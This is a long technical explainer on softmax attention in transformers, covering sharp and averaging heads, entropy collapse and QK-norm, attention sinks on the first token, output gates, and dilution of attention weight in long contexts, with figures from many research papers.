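The first token causes another problem, because many heads put a large weight on it regardless of the text. Suppose a row gives 0.9 to the first token and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 100 others. Its effective number of positions is 2.2, even though the rest of the row is as diffuse as possible. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *Contribution Weights* (2026) measured an average entropy of 1.21 nats with the first token included and 2.61 without it.

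### Looking up one item

As the temperature approaches 0, one position's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so the result r_i approaches that position's value, v_j. This suits tasks whose answer is in one place, such as finding the name that followed "Aunt".

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) call a function "sharp" if its output depends on a fixed number of inputs, however many it receives. Taking the maximum of a list is sharp because the result equals one of the items, but averaging isn't, since every item contributes. They trained a small model with one attention head to predict a property of the largest item in a set. On sets of up to 16 items, the sizes used in training, the head concentrated its weight on the largest item.

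A head with a temperature of exactly 0 would always be sharp, but Veličković and colleagues note that large transformers tend not to train well this way. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is A_ij (1 − A_ij), which is 0 when the weight is 0 or 1, so the gradient can't be used to improve the scores.

### Averaging many items

At a very high temperature every position gets a weight of 1/n, and the result is the mean of the values:

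r_i = (1/n) Σ_j v_j

A mean can measure how common something is. A head can compute the share of tokens that are digits if its scores are all equal and its value is 1 for a digit and 0 for any other token. In the eight-token text "BOS, call, 5, 5, 0, before, noon, tomorrow", the last position receives 3 × 1/8 = 0.375. With one value component for words about cooking and another for words about law, the same row would give a rough description of the topic.

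This head computes a proportion rather than a count, so six digits in sixteen tokens would also give 0.375. Recovering the count also requires the length of the text, which can come from a second value component that is 1 at BOS and 0 elsewhere. The result is then (0.375, 0.125), and dividing the first number by the second gives 3. Attention can't do that division, but a later MLP could approximate it.

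A row that is uniform over only some positions can encode their count directly. If BOS and every digit have the same high score and all other tokens have a much lower one, BOS gets a weight of about 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of digits. That weight is 0.25 for three digits and 0.10 for nine. Larger counts are harder to distinguish because the weights get closer together, and those for nine and ten digits differ by less than 0.01.

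Averaging discards the order of the tokens. Any rearrangement of the eight tokens gives 0.375, unless the values themselves carry information about position. Averaging n tokens also scales each token's value by 1/n. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one more digit changes the result by 0.001, which may be negligible next to what the residual stream already holds.

### Telling averaged items apart

Later layers can separate the items in a mixture if their values point in different directions. In the toy head's diffuse row, only "Sally" has a nonzero first value component. The first component of the output is 0.75, twice Sally's weight of about 0.37, so a later layer that reads only that direction gets a weakened copy with nothing mixed in from other tokens.

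The second component of the result, 0.22, is the sum of 0.18 from each "Aunt" and −0.14 from "was", but many other sets of weights would produce the same number. The two "Aunt" tokens also have identical values, so you can't tell from the result how the weight is split between them.

A head with 64-dimensional values can have at most 64 value directions that are all at right angles, so with more items than that, some must overlap. If each item's value is a random vector of length 1, the dot product of two values typically has a magnitude of about 1/√64, or 0.125. Suppose we read one item out of a uniform mixture of n by taking the dot product with its direction. The signal is then 1/n, and the interference from the other items is typically 0.125 × √(n − 1) / n. The signal is twice the interference for 17 items and equal to it for 65. Amplifying the result doesn't help, because it increases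 both by the same factor.

Averaging can also lose the links between items. The phrases "red square, blue circle" and "blue square, red circle" contain the same words, so uniformly averaging their word values gives the same result for both. The head can preserve the pairing only if earlier layers have combined the words, for example by copying "red" into the residual stream at "square".

### Why sharp rows need large weights

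A head can make one position stand out only if its scores are far enough apart, and the sizes of W_Q and W_K limit that distance. Veličković and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a row. In this notation, with the division by √d included, it is

max_j s_ij − min_j s_ij ≤ 2 σ_Q σ_K ‖x_i‖ max_j ‖x_j‖ / √d

Here σ_Q and σ_K are the largest singular values of W_Q and W_K, which are the largest factors by which these matrices can stretch a vector. A query is therefore at most σ_Q ‖x_i‖ long and a key at most σ_K ‖x_j‖. Their dot product lies between plus and minus the product of these two bounds, so two scores can differ by at most twice that product.

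The normalising step before each head keeps the lengths of the x vectors within a narrow range, so the gaps between scores can be increased mainly through the weight matrices. To put a weight of 0.99 on one position out of 1,000, a head must score that position 11.5 higher than the others, assuming the others have equal scores. Matrices with large entries allow such gaps but don't guarantee them, because the x vectors may not lie in the directions that the matrices stretch most.

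Veličković and colleagues also measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in Google's Gemma models from 2024, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The difference ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 across the heads of the 2-billion-parameter model and averaged 5.7. A difference of 5.7 gives the highest-scoring position about 300 times the weight of the lowest. The average for the 7-billion-parameter model was almost the same, at 5.8, but the maximum was 32.7.

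Training widens these gaps more and more slowly. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) analyses a head that should be very sharp, using the standard deviation of its scores, β, as an inverse temperature. Once β is large, most of the remaining errors occur when the two highest scores are nearly tied. The share of such cases falls as 1/β, and so does the loss they cause. Training increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of that loss, which falls as 1/β². As a result, β grows with the cube root of training time, so doubling the head's sharpness takes eight times as much training.

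In Pythia-12B, a research model from 2023, the scores of some attention heads grew in size at close to this rate late in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that this slow sharpening may explain why the loss of language models falls gradually. In a separate test, they trained a small model to match another model's logits directly, which removes the final softmax from the loss. The output layer's scores levelled off, but those of some attention heads kept growing. This makes attention a plausible bottleneck, though the theory leaves out gradient noise and the effects of particular optimisers.

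### Entropy collapse

Attention can become too peaked. Zhai and colleagues call it entropy collapse when attention entropy falls to pathologically low levels, and they found that this coincided with unstable training in models for images, speech and translation. In one vision transformer, doubling the learning rate made the entropy of all the attention layers fall to nearly 0, and training diverged.

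To test whether concentration could cause the instability, they cut the temperature of a vision transformer to 0.1 partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, entropy fell to nearly 0 and training became unstable. The early cut also pushed the curvature of the loss past the level at which gradient steps start to overshoot. When they made the cut at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, but it ended up less accurate than one they had left alone. So sudden sharpening can destabilise training, at least early on. But Liu and colleagues found very peaked heads in models that had trained successfully, so low entropy is not harmful in itself.

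Zhai and colleagues also proved a minimum entropy for weights of a given size. The minimum occurs when one position's score exceeds all the others by the same amount. For large scores, it shrinks roughly as n σ exp(−σ), where σ is a bound on the scores set by the query and key matrices and the input. In a row of five positions, the minimum is 0.24 nats for σ = 4 and 0.005 for σ = 8. Their remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a single learned number, so that the matrix's overall size changes more smoothly. Seven of eight training configurations diverged for a standard vision transformer, but all eight converged with σReparam, even without the normalising layers before each block.

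Many recent language models use query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, which dates from 2020. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small language models, gives the scores as

s_ij = γ × (q_i / RMS(q_i)) · (k_j / RMS(k_j))

where RMS is the root mean square of a vector's components and γ is a learned number. Every query and key now has length √d, so their dot product lies between −d and d. Only γ can still increase the scores without limit. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes what happened in a model for tabular data without this step: the attention scales grew, and then the gradients and the training loss jumped. With QK-norm the learned multipliers still grew in one layer, but the loss stayed almost constant.

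Where the normalisation applies also matters. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that attention scores kept growing when its model normalised the queries and keys of all heads in a layer together, because those of a few heads could become large while the total stayed fixed. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

A drawback of QK-norm is that it removes differences in query length that would let some rows be sharper than others. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* proposes encoding those differences in periodic features of fixed length. In tests on models with 190 million to 7 billion parameters, this method gave a lower loss than either QK-norm or standard attention.

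Another obstacle was that QK-norm needs the full keys, which some models store only in compressed form to save memory. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) avoided the problem by adjusting the learning rates of the query and key weights instead. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) later presented a way to use QK-norm without storing full keys.

A different approach, QK-Clip, shrinks a head's query and key weights only when its attention scores get too large. *Motif 3* (2026) uses it to train a large language model, checking the scores every ten steps and shrinking the weights of any head whose highest score exceeds 100, or 200 in the long-context stage. These limits still allow extremely peaked rows, so QK-Clip helps keep scores from growing too large without making attention diffuse.

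### How heads divide in trained models

Several 2026 papers sort heads by the shape of their rows. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) classified all the heads in five Pythia models from 2023, using a task where the model copies part of a sequence of just over twenty tokens. They averaged each head's last row of weights over many examples. A head could qualify as a first-token head if its average weight was above 0.30 on the first token, as a previous-token head if it was above 0.20 on the token just before, or as a repeated-token head if it was above 0.15 on the last occurrence of the current token.

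They divided each average by its threshold and required the highest ratio to be at least 1.5 times the next. If a head didn't meet this requirement, they called it diffuse if its entropy was at least 3 bits, or eight effective positions. If its entropy was lower, they assigned it the best role that passed its threshold, or called it diffuse if none did.

| Model | First-token | Previous-token | Repeated-token | Diffuse |
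|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 35.4% | 22.9% | 6.2% | 35.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 56.9% | 13.9% | 3.5% | 25.7% |
| Pythia 410M | 62.8% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 28.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 56.2% | 8.6% | 3.1% | 32.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 67.2% | 4.4% | 1.8% | 26.6% |

First-token heads are the largest group in every model except the smallest, where they tie with diffuse heads. But the labels are rough. A previous-token head may have little more than 0.20 of its weight on one token, which is hardly peaked, and the diffuse group includes some low-entropy heads that had no recognised role. Halving or doubling the role thresholds changed 7 to 35% of the labels.

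How many heads count as sharp or broad depends heavily on the thresholds. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) sorted the 100 heads of a model that passes its text through the same layers six times. Two were sharp, with entropy below 1.0, and seven were broad, with entropy above 4.0. Three put more than 0.35 of their weight on the previous token, and two put that much on the current one. The other 86 fit none of these groups. Individual heads mostly behaved the same way in all six passes.

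The definition of a first-token head varies just as much. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) requires more than 0.90 of the weight on the first token, measured at positions where the tokens are random. A head that gives it 0.5 would meet Makou and colleagues' rule but not this one. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) uses no threshold and classifies heads by which token most often contributes most to the output: the current token, the sink (typically the first token) or some other token.

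*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads of a larger model, Mistral-7B from 2023, on 2,048-token passages from novels. It found that 60% of all attention weight fell on sinks, defined broadly to include the first 64 positions, line breaks and any token that took more than 5% of a passage's total weight. Even so, the median head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks for only 3.8% of queries, so sinks usually share a row with other positions.

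Oskin then divided the remaining weight among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to distant content words. Of the heads, 1,005 were diffuse, 18 were mixed and one was nearly pure. In the median head, 23% of the non-sink weight went to its main operation. "Diffuse" here means spread over different operations, not over many positions, so a head that attends to one token at a time would still count as diffuse if it attended to the previous token in one row and a distant noun in the next.

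### What a row's shape can hide

A head with a uniform row may be averaging over positions, or it may be doing nothing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small by setting all the weights of some heads to zero. Such a head gives every position the same score, so its rows become uniform. When they removed 70% of the heads, starting with those with the smallest query weights, the average entropy rose from 2.01 to 3.56 nats, the effective number of positions rose from 11 to 51, and the average weight on the first token fell from 0.42 to 0.10. But the pruned heads copied nothing, because their value and output weights were also zero.

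Peaked rows can be just as misleading. In another version, Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the MLP neurons and left every head intact. Average entropy rose by only 0.17 nats, but the model chose the correct name in 17.7% of the prompts about two people, down from 94.8%. One name mover head put a weight of 0.65 on the wrong name and 0.05 on the right one. The head still looked up a single item, but the damaged residual stream led it to the wrong position.

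Rows can also become too peaked when a model processes data unlike its training data. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained small transformers to infer a polynomial from example points and predict its value at a new one. Predictions were nearly perfect when inputs and coefficients stayed within the training range of −1 to 1. With coefficients up to ten times larger, the mean squared error for straight lines rose from 0.000009 to 27, although ordinary least squares still gave exact answers.

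Naim and colleagues found that attention became more concentrated in a related test, where the example points stayed in the familiar range but the new point could lie up to nine times further out. The gap between the two highest scores in the first layer grew, and the effective number of positions, measured as 1 / Σ_j A_ij², fell to about 1.8, even though the model needs to combine several examples. Raising the temperature of the trained model didn't restore its accuracy, and strong flattening made large errors worse. Models trained with a higher temperature failed in the same way, as did models with other forms of attention. Too much concentration may contribute to the failure, but it can't be the only cause.

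## Why do many heads give most of their weight to the first token?

A head's attention weights at each position sum to 1, even when the text contains nothing for the head to copy. In a passage without names, a head that copies names still adds a weighted average of values to the residual stream at every position. If no key stands out, that average is a mixture of unrelated values, which later layers have to ignore or cancel.

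A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to copy. Trained models usually handle this with an attention sink, a position that receives large weight whatever its content. The sink is usually the first token. Its key matches almost every query, and its value vector is close to zero, so a head that puts nearly all its weight there copies almost no information.

To see the effect in the toy head, suppose that the last "Aunt" no longer matches "Sally". BOS already has a value of (0, 0), and we can turn it into a sink by raising its score from 0 to 6:

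| Token | Value | Score without sink | Weight | Score with sink | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.119 | 6 | 0.982 |
| Aunt | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.322 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Sally | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.002 |
| was | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Aunt | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.322 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Result | | | (0.24, 0.53) | | (0.005, 0.011) |

The sink also sets a threshold, so the head can give little weight to weak matches and most of its weight to strong ones. If only the sink and one matching position j have high scores, the match gets a weight of about 1 / (1 + exp(s_i1 − s_ij)). With a sink score of 6, the score of 4 that earlier gave "Sally" a weight of 0.88 gives it only 0.12, while a score of 9 gives it 0.95.

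### The discovery

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the pattern while trying to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The researchers tried keeping only the most recent ones while running Llama-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, on a book of 65,000 tokens. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

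When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of the book with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the specific words hardly mattered. They argue that the first tokens account for much of the softmax denominator, so deleting them redistributes a large weight over the remaining tokens.

Xiao and colleagues also suggested that the sink forms at the start because the causal mask lets every later position attend to the first tokens, so the model can learn to use them as a sink for the whole text. Llama-2 needed several of these tokens, probably because its training passages didn't begin with a consistent token. When they trained a 160-million-parameter model with the same learned token at the start of every passage, keeping that one token was enough.

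### The sink's key and value

A dot product depends on two lengths and an angle:

q_i · k_1 = ‖q_i‖ × ‖k_1‖ × cos(q_i, k_1)

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured these factors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The first token's key was much shorter than the average key, which lowers its score, but it pointed in nearly the same direction as most queries, and the large cosine more than offset the short length. The first token's value was also much shorter than average.

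The residual stream vector at the first position was much longer than those at other positions because a few of its components had extreme values, known as massive activations. The normalising step before each head removes the excess length but leaves those components dominant. The keys at the first position therefore lie in a different region from other keys.

Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3 in texts of 64 tokens. By this measure, 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B and 77% in GPT-2 XL had one. The figure for Llama 3 was 91% with random tokens, but 0% with a single token repeated 64 times. Llama 3 uses rotary embeddings, so the residual stream in such a repeated text is identical at every position. Every position then has the massive activations that usually distinguish the first, and the weight isn't concentrated on any one of them.

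Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters in which each head had an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to 0%, while 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key. The loss barely changed. When they gave the extra key a long, fixed value vector instead, the sink largely returned to the first token. So a small value vector is part of what makes a position useful as a sink.

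### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Each attention layer averages content across positions, and repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike. In a transformer without residual connections or nonlinear steps, the differences between these vectors shrink exponentially with depth. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that many heads stay inactive by giving most of their weight to the first token, and that this protects real models from this "over-mixing."

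They derive a bound on how much a small change at one position can affect the final vector at another. For a model with L layers, it has the form

effect of position j on position i ≤ C^L × Σ over paths from j to i (product of the weights along the path)

C limits how much any single layer can amplify a change. The weights are summed over heads, with an allowance for the residual connection. A path might run from "Sally" to "was" in one layer and from "was" to "Aunt" in the next. If a sink takes enough weight to reduce both attention weights tenfold, their product falls a hundredfold. The bound treats the weights as fixed, although in a real model changing the text also changes the weights.

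Barbero and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". When they removed BOS, the change affected the vectors at other positions much more, and the attention rows became more diffuse. This is good evidence that Gemma relies on its sink, but it doesn't show that a model trained without a sink would mix too much, because removing BOS from a model that has always had it does general damage. In one of their own small models, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

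The theory also predicts more sinks in models with longer training contexts and in larger models. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Those trained on 128-token contexts had almost no sinks, while longer contexts produced many more. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 rose with size:

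| Model | Layers | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 78% |

Both trends fit the theory, but each could have another explanation. A longer row gives an idle head more background positions to suppress, and a larger model may have more specialised heads, each needed less often in an average text.

### Heads that switch on and off

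In one first-layer head of Gemma 7B, the sink works as a default. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it; otherwise it attends to BOS. Barbero and colleagues compared the lengths of the value vectors and found that the apostrophe had the longest and BOS the shortest. The head therefore behaves like an if-else statement, copying a large value vector after an apostrophe and almost nothing elsewhere.

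Other heads give most of their weight to the first token only on some types of text. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head active when it adds substantially to the residual stream and dormant when it adds little. A head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B was dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attended to the first token, but active on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the loss on code but hardly affected the loss on Wikipedia, so a test on prose alone could have missed the head's function.

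To study how such heads develop, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer model on sequences of characters. Most characters followed fixed probabilities that depended only on the previous character, but each "t", "e" or space was followed by a copy of the character before it. The MLP learned the probabilities, and the single attention head learned the copying. At all other characters, where copying would only have hurt the prediction, the head attended to the first token, BOS.

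Guo and colleagues explain the sink as mutual reinforcement between BOS's high attention score and its small value vector. If the value is small, attending to BOS does less harm than attending to anything else, so training raises its score. Once most rows put their weight on BOS, any remaining content in its value affects many predictions, so training shrinks the value. They proved that, in a simplified version of the model, the score grows as half the logarithm of training time while the value is small and constant. OLMo-7B, an openly documented language model, changed similarly across its training checkpoints. In layer 24, the sinks' share of the attention weight rose quickly and settled between 0.9 and 1, and their values shrank.

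In this account, sinks and massive activations are also distinct. When Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer model with plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser, the massive activations disappeared but the sinks remained.

### A proof that some tasks require a sink

These experiments don't show whether softmax attention sometimes needs sinks or whether training merely favours them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require them.

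The task is an abstract version of what the apostrophe head does. Each token is a vector whose first three components mark it as BOS, as the trigger or as an ordinary token. The remaining components hold random content, except at BOS, where they are zero. Each sequence has one trigger, at a random position j. The model must output the average of tokens 2 to j at the trigger and the zero vector at every other position. Its loss is its largest error over all possible sequences and positions.

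Ran-Milo proves three theorems:

1. In a one-layer softmax model, the weight on BOS approaches 1 at every non-trigger position as the loss approaches 0. More exactly, for any ε and δ above 0 there is a loss below which, with probability at least 1 − δ, A_i1 is at least 1 − ε at all these positions.
2. In a softmax model with several layers, at least one layer must have such a sink for at least one non-trigger position after BOS, again with probability at least 1 − δ. This theorem assumes that the trigger is at position 3 or later.
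3. A one-layer model with ReLU attention can do the task perfectly with a weight of 0 on BOS at every non-trigger position.

ReLU attention replaces the softmax with max(0, s_ij), divided here by the number of visible tokens other than BOS. Its weights don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be 0.

The proof of the first theorem assumes, for contradiction, that a nearly perfect model keeps giving noticeable weight to ordinary tokens at non-trigger positions. The model's output at those positions must be almost zero. Other tokens can't be relied on to cancel an ordinary token's contribution, because the model must also succeed on short sequences that don't contain those other tokens. In these shorter sequences the ordinary token gets even more weight, since removing tokens from a row increases the weights of those that remain. W_OV must therefore map a sizeable set of ordinary tokens almost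 to zero.

That set contains two tokens, z and z′, that differ clearly in a single content component. In the sequences "BOS, z, trigger" and "BOS, z′, trigger", with the same trigger token t, the correct outputs at the trigger are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2, which differ clearly. But the model has reduced the contributions of z and z′ to almost nothing, and BOS also contributes almost nothing, so both actual outputs are close to multiples of the vector W_OV t. If we choose z and z′ to differ in a direction perpendicular to that vector, the outputs are almost equal in that direction even though the targets differ, so the model can't be nearly perfect. A nearly perfect model has to preserve the ordinary tokens' content for the trigger, so at other positions it can put weight only on BOS.

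Ran-Milo then trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens. The one-layer softmax model put almost all its weight on BOS at every non-trigger position, with negligible variation across 1,000 test sequences. An otherwise identical ReLU model was about as accurate and had no sink. Softmax models with two layers and two heads per layer had sinks in every head, but a model with four layers and four heads per layer had at least one head without a sink.

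The theorems cover only attention layers with a single head, without MLPs or residual connections. A layer with two heads could avoid a sink at the non-trigger positions. Both heads could compute the same uniform average of the tokens after BOS, with opposite signs, so that their outputs cancel. At the trigger, the second head could attend to BOS, leaving the first head's average intact. Trained multi-head models did form sinks in Ran-Milo's experiments, but the theorems don't prove that they must.

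The task also requires an output of almost exactly zero on every sequence, while a language model can tolerate some noise. The second theorem doesn't identify which layer has the sink. The result best explains why a head with an on-off job has a sink, but it doesn't establish that every sink in a language model comes from such a job.

### The circuit behind the sink in GPT-2

A head can have a reason to use a sink without that determining how the model builds one. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the construction in GPT-2 small. This model adds a learned bias b_Q to every query, so each score includes the term

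b_Q · (W_K x_j)

The term depends on the position attended to but not on the query's content, so if it is large at position 1, it raises that position's score in every row.

GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with extreme values in a few components. W_K and b_Q give those components large coefficients, so the term above becomes very large at position 1.

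Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of this circuit on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average weight on position 1 in the second half of each passage, leaving out the earliest layers:

| Change to the model | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set b_Q to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
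| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Remove the three key components with the most extreme signal | 0.367 |
| Remove three random key components | 0.563 |

Which token comes first makes no difference to the attention sink (the large weight on the first position), but changing any part of the proposed circuit weakens it. Setting the query bias b_Q to zero still leaves almost half of the sink, so the bias can't be the whole explanation.

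Sinks also form in many models that have no query bias and in many that have no position vectors in the residual stream, so these models must build them differently. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that in some newer models, the way variation is distributed across the residual stream changes about two to three layers before the sink appears. When they altered this distribution directly, later sinks became weaker in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but stronger in gpt-oss.

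### Letting a head write nothing

If sinks exist because weights must sum to 1, relaxing that rule should make them unnecessary. Gu and colleagues found evidence for this in models with one billion parameters. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10.

A smaller change adds a constant to the softmax denominator:

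A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than 1, and the missing share copies nothing. If b is 6 in the toy head's row without a sink, the weights sum to 0.02 and the result is (0.005, 0.011), which is the same result as when BOS is the sink.

With b fixed at 0, the constant is 1, which may be too small to matter. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model this way, and its perplexity still rose to 29,214 when they discarded the first tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, learn the constant instead. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes this as adding e^s to the denominator, where s is a learned number. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes the same step as giving each head an extra score, then discarding that score's share of the softmax without rescaling the other weights.

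The learned constant hasn't removed the first-token sink from gpt-oss. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports massive activations at the first token of the 20-billion-parameter version, and a sink whose strength rises and falls from layer to layer. The strength may vary because the model alternates between full attention and attention to a local window, which often excludes the first token. The paper's hypothesis is that gpt-oss still uses BOS to add a fixed vector to the residual stream, which a constant without a value can't do. But the extra key in the experiment by Gu and colleagues had no value either, and the sink moved completely from the first token to that key. Their models were much smaller, and an extra key also gives each query its own score, while the constant in gpt-oss is the same for every query.

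Output gates have had a larger measured effect. In the design that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, recommend, the head multiplies each component of its result by a number between 0 and 1 before applying W_O:

gated result = r_i × sigmoid(W_G x_i), component by component

W_G is a learned matrix and x_i is the normalised stream at the position that receives the content. If the gate is close to 0, the head writes almost nothing, however its attention weights are distributed. Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token:

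| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| One per component of each head's result | 0.12 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the values instead of the result | 0.22 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

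In layer 21, the most effective gate reduced the first token's share of the weight from 83% to 4%. The weaker gates' results fit the idea that sinks serve idle heads, because these gates can't always shut off an idle head. A gate on the values can't respond to the position that is reading, a shared gate can't close one head while leaving another open, and a gate that never falls below 0.5 can't close at all. The value gate also cut the average of the layers' largest activations from 1,053 to 125 but left a sizeable sink, which is further evidence that sinks don't depend on massive activations.

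Gated models predict better for other reasons besides removing the sink. The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 left the sink almost intact but still achieved nearly half the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between W_V and W_O.

A closed gate prevents mixing just as a sink does, so under the over-mixing theory a model may need some way to keep a head's output small, but not necessarily a sink. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, couldn't reproduce the effect of gating in much smaller models, with about one million parameters. They note that Kimi K3, a recent model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gates in its full-attention layers.

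### How to read a sink in a heat map

A bright first column usually means that a head is writing little at those positions. A quick way to check is to multiply each weight by the length of the transformed value. Deleting the column and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 can be misleading. In the toy row with a sink, each "Aunt" would then have a weight of 0.37, and the head would seem to attend mainly to those two tokens, although it copies almost nothing from either.

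Some sinks can still carry information. BOS normally can't hold anything about the text, because it is the same token every time and the causal mask prevents it from attending to other tokens. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) lifted the mask for the BOS row in one layer while the model read the prompt, so that BOS could collect content from all of it. Accuracy averaged over four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in four vision-language models, compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The standard deviations were about 1 point, but all four models improved. So later positions can use what a sink contains, and not every head that attends to BOS discards the content it reads there. Once BOS held content from the prompt, the model also gave BOS less weight and the prompt itself more.

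That experiment changed the model's mask, so it doesn't show that ordinary BOS sinks hold such content. Full stops and line breaks further into the text can also act as sinks. They can attend to earlier tokens, so earlier layers may have copied part of the preceding text to them. If a passage starts without BOS, the first position holds an actual word, which may also matter.

The attention weight on BOS can carry information even when the content of BOS is constant. In the digit-counting head described earlier, the weight on BOS fell as the number of digits rose. If the value of BOS isn't quite zero, a later layer can read the number of digits from how much of that value the head copies. It therefore helps to keep the first column of the attention pattern in view and check the same head on several kinds of text before calling it inactive.

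## Does a peaked row stay peaked as the context grows?

A head that produces a peaked row in a short text produces a more diffuse one in a long text, unless its scores change to compensate. Suppose we add tokens with a score of 0 to the toy head's five-token example. Sally's score is still 4, but each extra token adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator, which was 62.03. With 100 extra tokens, Sally's weight falls from 0.88 to 54.60 / 162.03, or 0.34. With 1,000, it falls to 0.05. "Sally" still has about 55 times the weight of each extra token, but the head's output is now mostly an average of a thousand irrelevant values. Researchers call this dilution, dispersion or attention fading.

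### How large a gap the head needs

As explained earlier, a target that leads n − 1 equal competitors by a gap Δ gets a weight of 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−Δ)), which is the softmax with its numerator and denominator divided by the exponential of the target's score. Solving for the gap that gives the target a weight of A yields

Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(A / (1 − A))

| Positions in the row | Gap for a weight of 0.5 | Gap for a weight of 0.9 |
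|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

Making the text ten times longer raises the score gap the target needs to keep the same weight by about 2.3. Because the softmax is exponential, that increase multiplies the ratio between the target's weight and each competitor's by about ten. To reach a weight of 0.9, the target needs 81 times the weight of each competitor in a row of 10, and 9 million times in a row of a million.

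In real text, competing tokens have different scores, and those that score close to the target take most of the weight it loses. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that if at least m positions score within Δ of the target, the target's weight is at most 1 / (1 + m exp(−Δ)). If one token in every hundred scores within 3 of the target, the target's weight is at most 0.67 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.02 in a text of 100,000.

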